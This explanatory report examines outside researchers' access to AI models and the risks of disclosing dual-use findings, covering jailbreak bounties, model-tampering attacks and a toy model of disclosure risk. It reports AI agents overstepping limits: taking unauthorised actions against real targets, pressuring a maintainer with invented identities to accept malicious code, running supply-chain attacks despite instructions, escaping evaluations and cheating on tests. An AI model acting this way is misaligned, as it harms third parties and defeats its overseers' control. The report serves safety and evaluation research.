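# Outside researchers' access to AI models and the risk of disclosing dual-use capabilities

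## What access do outside researchers get, and what counts as a dual-use disclosure?

An outside researcher is anyone who studies an AI model without working for the company that developed it. Some outside researchers test a model under an agreement with its developer, often before release. Others open an account like any customer. Both groups look for flaws that the developer missed, and some of what they find is dual-use, meaning that it can be used to protect people or to harm them. For example, a model that finds security holes in software helps both the people who repair the software and the people who want to break into it. Outside testing can uncover dangerous capabilities earlier, but it also increases the number of people who could reveal them.

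Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, was in this position in early 2026. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, let Mozilla's engineers try an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, on Firefox. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. Mythos Preview turned up 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, according to the company's own account in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. Mozilla describes the two batches in different words, so the counts may not compare exactly.)

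By the end of that work, Mozilla's engineers knew where 271 vulnerabilities were in a browser people were still using, and they knew that a model could find vulnerabilities at that rate. Both facts would be useful to an attacker. Firefox 150 removed most of the list's value, at least for users who updated. Knowing that the model works remains useful after the patch, because anyone who gets access to it, or to a model as good, can use it on other software. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as having seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. Capability gain means how far a finding takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. On that evidence, the gain here was in speed and quantity, which is enough to help an attacker who cannot hire elite researchers.

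Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave the model to a small group of organisations under Project Glasswing, and in August 2026 it began offering the successor, Claude Mythos 5, to more defenders through a security product (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Such restrictions control who can use a model, but not what those users later say.

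### Who gets in, and how far

Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, distinguish research that the developer authorises ("second-party") from fully independent research ("third-party"). Companies now use "third-party" for evaluators they chose themselves, so "invited" and "uninvited" are clearer terms. An invited evaluator tests a model under an agreement with its developer, while an uninvited researcher has no agreement and uses ordinary public access. Harrington and Vermeulen also reserve the term "external researcher" for people who work not-for-profit or for a public-interest mission. That definition would exclude commercial firms such as Accenture, whose AI business now evaluates Anthropic's models, so a broader one fits current practice better.

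Uninvited researchers get roughly the same access as paying customers. When Harrington and Vermeulen surveyed six developers in 2024, many of them let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) through an API, the interface programs use to query a model on the company's servers. Researchers often had no access to the base model or the filters around it. They also risked losing their accounts if they tested the model for harmful behaviour, because developers enforced their terms of service against evaluation work and few had an adequate appeals process.

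*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out another limit of testing a released product. The product's protections hide what the model could do without them, and testers find a dangerous capability only after the public already has the model. Invited evaluators can start earlier, though often not by much. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

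Testers can have three levels of access to the model itself. With black-box access, they send queries and see the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) or log-probabilities (how likely the model rated each possible next word). White-box access is full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model. None of these levels requires the tester to hold the weights, the learned numbers that would let anyone with enough computing power run a copy of the model. Charnock and colleagues note that structured access, in which the tester works through a controlled interface, can offer some grey-box and white-box tools while the weights stay with the developer.

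An embedded evaluator is invited to work inside an AI company with some of the access that employees have. The arrangement is new. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

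OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that, depending on the assessment, they can see model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's part as a team of six for four months "with scoped rules of access".

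How much of this access counts as embedded evaluation is disputed. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, sets the standard as the access that a company's own highly privileged employees have, with exceptions for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's assessors fall well short of this standard, because none can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to staff at all. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees beyond a pre-approved list, and that no standards for embedded evaluation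 exist yet.

The term "embedded" describes where evaluators work and gives little indication of what they can do to the model. METR's team works in Anthropic's offices but cannot see the architecture, while a white-box tester could in principle work remotely. Charnock and colleagues similarly treat access to the model, information about it and time to test it as three independent quantities.

### Safeguards, and models without them

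Developers train models to refuse certain requests. They also use classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' prompts or the model's answers and block those they classify as harmful. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour rather than a single bad answer.

Safeguards make a model's capabilities hard to measure. If a model refuses to write an attack, the tester cannot tell whether it is able to. Developers can therefore give invited evaluators a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, or switch off the classifiers for them. Charnock and colleagues value this access because it gives a better idea of the upper bound of what a model can do, and of how much protection the filters add. It also removes the need to find a jailbreak, which an uninvited researcher would have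 to do to see the same behaviour. But it gives more people an unguarded model, and Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator with bad intentions could ask the helpful-only version for help with a cyberattack.

### Four kinds of sensitive information

Arguments about disclosure often run together four things that harm different people and call for different remedies.

Evidence that a capability exists is the least specific kind of dual-use disclosure. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing and said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Its researchers published a technical account the same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues' *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). Nobody could break into a computer using the announcement alone, but criminals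 and hostile states could learn from it that popular browsers had flaws a model could find and that it was worth looking for them. Everyone who depends on the software is a possible victim, though the people who defend it could learn of the danger from the same announcement. Anthropic published the fact but withheld the model. Such evidence cannot be made secret again once it is public, and no software patch can address it.

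A working method for bypassing a safeguard is more immediately useful. If a model can write cyberattacks, a universal jailbreak gives that capability to anyone who has the prompt and an account. The people at risk are those the capability could be used against, so the harm depends on what the safeguard was blocking. A jailbreak of a weak model may yield nothing that a search engine would not. The developer's reputation suffers too. Testers with deep access can learn a lot about bypassing safeguards without setting out to attack anything. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and study its classifiers learn bypass strategies and weak points that would help an adversary. Private reporting is useful because the developer can usually repair the safeguard if the model runs on its own servers.

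Disclosing a hazardous output itself also counts as a dual-use disclosure. Each of the 271 Firefox flaws was such an output until Mozilla fixed it. The harm falls on users of the flawed software, who may never have used an AI model, and an attacker who obtains the details no longer needs the model. Tests of dangerous capability can routinely produce such outputs. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) recall in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic measured Mythos Preview by having it search for novel zero-days, so a successful test left the testers holding real, unrepaired flaws. They were most worried about the next stage, in which the model turned vulnerabilities into parts of an attack and combined them into a complete one. Hazardous outputs in biology are worse because a software patch can't protect people against a pathogen design.

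Leaking a developer's trade secrets differs from a dual-use disclosure because the harm falls on the developer. A model's architecture, the computing power behind it and its training methods are very valuable to rivals. A grey-box tester might uncover some of this unintentionally, because log-probabilities can reveal a model's size. Anthropic gives two separate reasons why it cannot publish everything: some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive.

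Commercial secrets and dual-use information are hard to separate in negotiations over access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites a person with knowledge of past dealings who said that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. How a classifier works, for example, can be both commercially valuable and useful to an attacker. But a company that withholds a fact to keep it from competitors is not protecting the public from misuse, so the two reasons for withholding information deserve separate scrutiny.

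A dual-use disclosure gives someone evidence of a dangerous capability, a working bypass or a hazardous output that they did not already have. Disclosing a trade secret counts only if it would also help an attacker. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) found no standard definition of a dual-use AI capability. It borrowed one from Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. That definition covers high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control by deception. Many of the experts interviewed for the paper thought such definitions too vague. With a vague definition, a company afraid of liability may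 report everything and swamp the recipients, while one unsure of its legal protection may report too little.

### From access to publication

In an orderly case a finding passes through five stages, and it can escape at each.

1. Access. The developer gives the tester an account, an interface or a desk. A thief could take the tester's credentials, and a dishonest tester could misuse the model. Temporary accounts, logs of who did what, and limits on each person's access to what the task requires all reduce the exposure, and Charnock and colleagues note that other industries use them routinely.
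2. Discovery. The tester now has notes, transcripts and perhaps a list of live vulnerabilities, which need safe storage. Some of the knowledge is only in the tester's head, where no access control reaches it.
3. Report. The tester tells someone who can act, and that person varies with the finding. Mozilla can repair Firefox and Anthropic cannot; Anthropic can repair Claude's safeguards and Mozilla cannot. Evidence of a capability has no single repairer. For that case O’Brien and colleagues proposed a coordinator, a clearinghouse that would take reports from finders and pass the important ones to defenders in government and industry before the public hears of them. Each recipient is also a new place from which the report can leak.
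4. Fix. The maintainers or the developer repair the fault, usually under an embargo, an agreed delay between the private report and publication. The wait is dangerous because someone else may find the same flaw. The repair is not entirely safe either, since an attacker can study a patch to learn what it mended and then go after users who have not installed it.
5. Publication. The tester or the developer makes the finding public, perhaps after redaction, the removal of sensitive passages. Too much detail at this point hands over the method, and too little leaves other researchers unable to check the claim.

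In coordinated disclosure, security researchers report a flaw privately and delay publishing it. Anthropic's *Securing critical software for the AI era* describes a partial form of publication for unrepaired flaws. The company published a cryptographic hash of the details of many such vulnerabilities and promised to release the specifics once a fix was in place. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document. It does not reveal the contents, but once the document is released, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is the same. Anthropic could thus commit publicly to its findings without revealing them. Outsiders still had to wait for the details before they could judge whether the flaws were serious.

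Uninvited researchers can skip the middle steps of this sequence. Someone who finds a jailbreak through an ordinary account can post it the same day, and the developer may learn of it only when the public does.

### Disclosures, leaks and private reports

Public disclosure is a deliberate release to everyone. A leak is a release, deliberate or careless, that breaks a duty to keep the information private, whether it reaches one person or millions. An uninvited researcher who never promised secrecy and posts a jailbreak has disclosed it but not leaked it, though the developer may still close the researcher's account. An embedded evaluator who posted the same jailbreak in breach of a contract would have leaked it, and the post would help attackers just as much.

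Companies that worry about leaks from evaluators are often worried about rivals. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded staff could carry proprietary information to competitors. It also reported that the parties had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator from serving at two companies at once. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who reviews several companies could transfer know-how unintentionally. Such leaks would damage the developer and could spread a dangerous capability to another laboratory, but they would not make an attack available to the public.

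A private report to a competitor can be a legitimate disclosure. If a way past one company's safeguards also works on another's model, the second company needs to know, and O'Brien and colleagues say developers should build working relationships for such cases with other AI companies, among others. Reports to governments also go to a chosen recipient without publication, in the hope of a response before attackers find the same method. They can have large consequences even if the method is never made public, and a report by Amazon researchers of a flaw in Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, preceded that model's suspension. Governments also conduct cyber operations, so an official recipient may use what it learns for offense as well as defense.

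## What do outside researchers find that developers miss?

The main argument for accepting these risks is that outsiders find dangerous flaws that a developer's staff would miss or find later. A developer employs many people who know its models and probably far fewer who know how intruders break into company networks. Several hundred strangers will also try things that a dozen employees would not think of. And an employee who finds a serious problem a week before a launch has a reason to hope it is minor.

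The best-supported argument for outside testing is that outsiders bring expertise the developer may lack. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI also does its own testing, but CAISI found two new vulnerabilities, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Under some conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent could reach and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team then got past those protections by combining conventional security skills with knowledge of how AI agents fail, which a specialist in only one of those fields might not have done. The resulting attack worked about half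 the time.

Independence is harder to test. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can publish only its best runs, while an outside reviewer has no clear conflict of interest. But according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), access to leading systems still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to black-box queries. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back therefore has some stake in its relationship with the developer, though a smaller one than an employee has in the launch.

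### How a capability test can mislead

A test can miss a dangerous capability that the model has (a false negative), and a developer that trusts the result may release the model with too little protection. A test can also overstate what the model can do (a false positive), which may lead a developer that trusts it to hold back a model that was safe to release.

Refusals can easily lead testers to underestimate what a model can do. Suppose a tester asks a model for 100 working attacks on software. The model refuses 90 times, and five of its ten answers work. If the tester counts refusals as failures, the measured success rate is 5%. If the model had answered every request, the rate could have been anywhere from 5% to 95%, because the tester doesn't know how many of the other 90 attacks would have worked. An attacker who later finds a jailbreak will see more of the model's actual ability than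 the tester did.

Using a jailbreak in the test only partly solves this. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, but only 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. An uninvited researcher who gets past the safeguards may therefore see less than the model can do. The gap between the two jailbreaks also worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that attackers could develop others that reduce the model's performance less.

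Reading a model's written reasoning helps testers tell whether it is unwilling or unable to do something, but some developers share less of that reasoning than others. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. The researchers had the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5, so they had less evidence for judging GPT-5.

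What evaluators find also depends on their time and computing budget. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the limit on how much computing power agents could use, the agents' measured capability changed.

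False positives can come from the model or from the test. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut can get credit for a skill it didn't use. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

An AISI test from December 2026 could both overstate and understate what AI models can do in a real attack. The institute built Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that imitates a fictional research company's well-defended network. With safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and there were no human defenders to respond, so the attack may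 have been easier than a real one. But AISI said that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could improve the models' performance. It regards the results as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

### Does deeper access find more?

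In early 2024, nearly all known outside audits of closed models were black-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explained what such audits miss. The paper bases its argument on a survey of earlier research and reports no experiments of its own.

Querying a model can prove that it can give a harmful answer, but not that it never will, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Black-box testers also cannot study a filter separately from the model, so they may not know which of the two blocked a request. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without correcting the underlying fault.

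Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference between black-box and white-box access with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit conservatives or liberals. With black-box access, the auditor can compare answers and hope the examples are representative. With white-box access, the auditor can also test whether a classifier can predict the user's politics from the model's internal activations. If it can't, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander, which is stronger evidence against sycophancy than even-handed answers are.

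"Outside-the-box" access covers material such as training data, source code and the developer's own test results. Researchers who inspected widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked, which would be hard to establish by prompting a model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum because it shows how the system behaves in practice and carries fewer risks than deeper access. An ordinary customer may be unable to trigger a flaw that appears only after someone alters the model's internals.

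Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured part of the difference in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight "unlearning" methods to train knowledge of hazardous biology out of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They saved eight versions per method and added one model that other researchers had released, for a total of 65. Then they tried to bring the knowledge back with eleven attacks, five that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or activations.

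Before unlearning, the model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. The unlearning method with the best overall results cut this to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, but the best attack on the model's internals raised it to 66%. Someone who tested the unlearned model with prompts alone would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, when almost all of it was recoverable.

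The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI researchers then tried a prompt attack of their own, which they kept secret from most of their co-authors, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. If anything, the comparison overstates how well black-box testing works, because some of the prompt attacks used information from inside the model to choose their wording.

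This is good evidence that prompts alone can miss a capability, but it comes from a single family of small models. When Che and colleagues repeated the work on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompting, but the sample was too small to establish a reliable correlation between the two. It is also unclear how much the result matters for a closed model that customers cannot fine-tune. Che and colleagues argue that it is still informative because results from altered models help predict how well unseen prompt attacks will do. With four predictors, adding those results modestly raised the correlation between predicted and actual success, from 0.77 to 0.83.

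*TamperBench* (2026) makes such tests easier to repeat by combining attacks of this kind, defences against them and standard measurements in one toolkit. But most outsiders can run it only on open models. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes grey-box and white-box access at the leading companies as "highly limited", so the size of the gap on the most capable models is largely unknown outside those companies.

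### What contests and bounties have found

The argument from numbers is easiest to check where a developer has invited many people to attack its safeguards. Anthropic has done this several times with its constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained using a written list of permitted and forbidden content. All the tests below concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

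The first was a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for privately reported flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took part, according to the company's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody found one. The estimate relies partly on participant surveys, which drew fewer than 60 responses, since payments at $50 a response came to less than $3,000.

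In February 2025, Anthropic opened a test of the system to everyone for a week. Its web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants (one of them a team) did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

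The open crowd succeeded and the selected one failed, but the results are hard to compare because the questions were different and the filters may have been too. Anthropic describes the version of the filters in the closed bounty as a prototype that refused too many harmless requests, which probably made it harder to break. The number of participants is also uncertain. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so the total may leave out everyone who failed it.

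Anthropic identifies two features of the open test as unrealistic, and both made the test easier for participants. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have repaired them. The grader was also imperfect, and Anthropic found that 0.26% of submissions should have had a different outcome.

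In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported on four later or rebuilt versions. They counted a flaw as serious if one attack got past the filters on more than five of eight questions and drew answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

| System tested | Attempts | Serious flaws | Serious flaws per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
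| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage filter that also reads the model's activations | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

In about 1,736 hours, testers found one serious flaw in the last system, and it took 30 hours to find. The drop in the rate from the third system to the fourth could easily be chance, because at the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between one and two serious flaws.

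According to a footnote in the paper, participants in the bounty made 569,000 attempts on the third system without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty alone would have given Anthropic false reassurance. For the hardest flaws, skill and tools seem to have mattered more than the number of people looking.

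Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI also found a way past the safeguards of every system it examined in two years of testing. But over several generations of models, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to hours. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As safeguards improve, amateurs may find less, and most discoveries may come from people with time, tools and training.

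### AISI's tests with safeguards off

Contests measure whether people can get past a safeguard. AISI skips that step in its cyber tests by turning off the developers' cyber classifiers. While comparing two cyber ranges in late July 2026, AISI ran seven models on them a total of 122 times and gave the agents (models working on their own over many steps) access to the open internet.

In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

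In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

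AISI's own choices explain part of this. It had misconfigured some tasks, so that the agent wrongly believed it had to go beyond the intended scope to succeed, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" with internet access on and classifiers off. But misconfiguration does not explain everything, because agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions for solving the task as intended. AISI does not know to what extent the agents believed their targets were real. The incident shows that these models can behave this way, but 122 runs under unusual conditions do not establish how often they would do so in ordinary use.

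In September AISI published a more controlled test, this time in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested before its public release, completed an unauthorised attack on simulated open-source software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked others. The test's main weakness is that a model may behave differently if it notices the simulation. AISI had also switched off the classifiers again, and OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour.

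OpenAI described Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for misaligned behaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In AISI's test, however, Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to complete an unauthorised attack.

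Both results can be correct. OpenAI simulated its employees' everyday programming, while AISI ran a security test with the model's classifiers off. A model could improve at ordinary work and get worse under AISI's conditions. This is probably the clearest 2026 example of an outside test changing the conclusion suggested by a developer's results. It is weaker evidence that a stake in the launch biases developers, since the difference between the tests is enough to explain the disagreement.

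### What the developers already knew

An outside finding adds less if the developer already had it. The general problem behind AISI's July incident was not new to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose own testing had produced serious unauthorised attacks, as Help Net Security recounts. Earlier that month Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had disclosed a breach by AI agents, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal evaluations (METR investigated afterwards). Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own evaluations, after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet. AISI says, however, that it had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people.

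Anthropic's own researchers also documented Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws, so that discovery did not depend on Mozilla's work on Firefox.

Outside researchers usually cannot tell whether a developer already knew about a flaw they report, because developers do not publish everything they find. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once gave METR a formal statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. Such a statement helps readers trust the findings, but it doesn't show whether METR or OpenAI made them first.

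More testers also produce more reports that give the developer no new information. Two people can find the same weakness, or someone can submit an attack that fails when an expert checks it. Even among the four successful entries in Anthropic's public test, only one fully met the company's definition of a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues give the bounties' totals for attempts and serious flaws, but not for duplicate or worthless reports. Without that number, it is hard to say how much reviewing each useful finding required.

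None of these tests measures how much sooner outsiders find a flaw. To measure that, a developer would have to give its own staff and an outside team the same model, access and number of hours, keep their findings separate, and record when each team first found each flaw. Che and colleagues compared types of attack, not how quickly insiders and outsiders find flaws. The closest figures are the discovery times in Anthropic's bounties. For the oldest system in the table, participants reported an average of 27 hours to find each of four universal jailbreaks, and for the second system one participant needed 100 hours. The second system took longer to break, at least for the people who succeeded, but we can't tell from these times how long Anthropic's own engineers would have needed.

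## How does each added researcher change the risk of disclosure?

Testers in Anthropic's bounties needed tens of hours to find some of the flaws, which is a good reason to let more people look. But adding testers raises both the chance of discovery and the chance of disclosure, at different rates.

A toy model makes the difference visible. It is this report's own illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose n outside researchers test an AI system that has a particular flaw. Each finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Each finder then publishes it (or leaks it) before there is a fix with probability d. The chance that all n researchers miss the flaw is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A given researcher both finds the flaw and publishes it early with probability qd, so the chance of early disclosure is 1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ. With q =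 0.1 and d = 0.05:

| Researchers | Someone finds the flaw | Someone publishes it before a fix |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.1% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 22.2% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 39.4% |

Going from ten researchers to 50 raises the chance of discovery by 34 percentage points and the chance of disclosure by 17. Going from 50 to 100 raises the chance of disclosure by another 17 points but barely raises the chance of discovery.

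The chance of discovery levels off first because discovery takes only one finder. A second finder tells the developer nothing new but can still publish. Out of a hundred researchers, ten find the flaw on average, so nine are redundant for discovery, but all ten might publish. With these numbers, the 31st researcher is the first to add more to the chance of disclosure than to the chance of discovery. Thirty isn't necessarily the right number of researchers, because the benefit of finding a flaw may be much larger or smaller than the harm from early publication.

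Hard flaws are different. If q is only 0.001, a hundred researchers have a 9.5% chance of finding the flaw and a 0.5% chance of disclosing it early, and doubling the group nearly doubles both figures. The levelling-off is therefore a good reason not to send more people after easy flaws, but a weak reason not to send more after hard ones. However, a developer that recruits hundreds of people to look for a rare universal jailbreak will also have many of them finding the same ordinary jailbreaks.

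### Relaxing the assumptions

Researchers with the same training and tools tend to find and miss the same flaws. Suppose no one in the group can find half of all flaws, and each researcher has a 0.2 chance of finding any other flaw, so the average chance across all flaws is still 0.1. Ten researchers then have a 44.6% chance of finding a given flaw instead of 65.1%, while the chance of early disclosure hardly changes, at 4.8%. Adding more researchers of this kind can never raise the chance of discovery above 50%. Someone with a different background could find flaws the group would miss, as CAISI's team did when it applied conventional security skills to ChatGPT Agent.

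Decisions to publish can also be correlated. When publication is deliberate, six METR employees who share a contract and an employer are closer to one potential publisher than to six. Any of the six could still disclose something by accident, such as by losing a laptop.

In the basic model, every finder also has a chance to publish before the fix, however many colleagues have already reported the flaw. In practice, the first private report starts a repair. If the repair were instant and every finder who didn't publish reported the flaw, only the first finder could disclose it early. The chance of early disclosure would then be d times the chance of discovery, so it could never exceed d. It would be 3.3% for ten researchers and 5.0% for a hundred, compared with 39.4% for a hundred in the basic model. Real repairs fall between these cases, but evidence that a capability exists can't be repaired.

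Finders who tell nobody increase the risk, because their discoveries don't lead to repairs. If half of all finders stay silent and 5% still publish, publishers make up 10% of those who speak up, and the ceiling on the risk doubles to 10%.

So far, keeping outsiders away has brought the risk to zero, which is unrealistic because attackers search too. Add five attackers who are as good as the researchers, and assume that the developer's own staff miss the flaw. With no outside researchers, at least one attacker finds it 41% of the time. Now bring in a hundred researchers. If the first private report brings an instant repair, attackers get the flaw (by finding it first or by reading about it) only 9.5% of the time. If no repair ever comes, they get it 64% of the time. The speed of repair therefore decides whether the hundred researchers make things better or worse, and it matters more than any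 plausible change in their number. (A published flaw also reaches many more attackers than a privately found one, so the two outcomes aren't equally harmful.)

Vetting lowers d. If it halves d to 0.025, a hundred researchers with no repair give a 22.1% chance of early disclosure, about the same as 50 unvetted researchers. Vetting doesn't reduce discovery unless it also keeps out the best finders. Charnock and colleagues include personnel screening among the safeguards that other industries use routinely. Screening may catch people who are malicious or have a record of carelessness, but it is much less likely to catch a conscientious researcher who concludes that the public ought to know.

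### The unilateralist's curse

A group can disclose too much even when all its members mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) opens with an imaginary group of scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help people prepare defences, or it could help someone build a weapon. Most of the scientists think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the news soon spreads widely.

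In their mathematical version, n people all want what is best for everyone. An action has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, and each acts if their estimate is positive. When V is negative, a given person acts wrongly with probability 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x. The probability that at least one person acts is 1 − F(−V)ⁿ.

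Suppose the true value of publishing is −1 and researchers' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so a typical error is as large as the harm. A single researcher then publishes with probability 15.9%. The probability that at least one researcher publishes is about 58% with five researchers and about 82% with ten.

The outcome in this example depends on the most optimistic estimate, and the most optimistic of ten estimates is usually higher than the most optimistic of two. This happens even though nobody is selfish or biased, since the errors average out to zero. Bostrom and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the item's value most.

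The curse depends on how many people hold the finding, which is smaller than the number with access. If the 15.9% replaces the 5% in the two-probability model, and there is no repair, the chance that at least one of a hundred researchers discloses a flaw early is about 80%. But that figure assumes that whether to publish is a close call. If publishing is worth −3 on the same scale, a single researcher gets it wrong about once in 740 cases, and at least one of ten does so about 1.3% of the time. The curse is mostly a problem for findings on which reasonable people could disagree, as they probably would about many jailbreaks.

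Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so, until the group no longer acts too often. They suggest several ways to achieve this.

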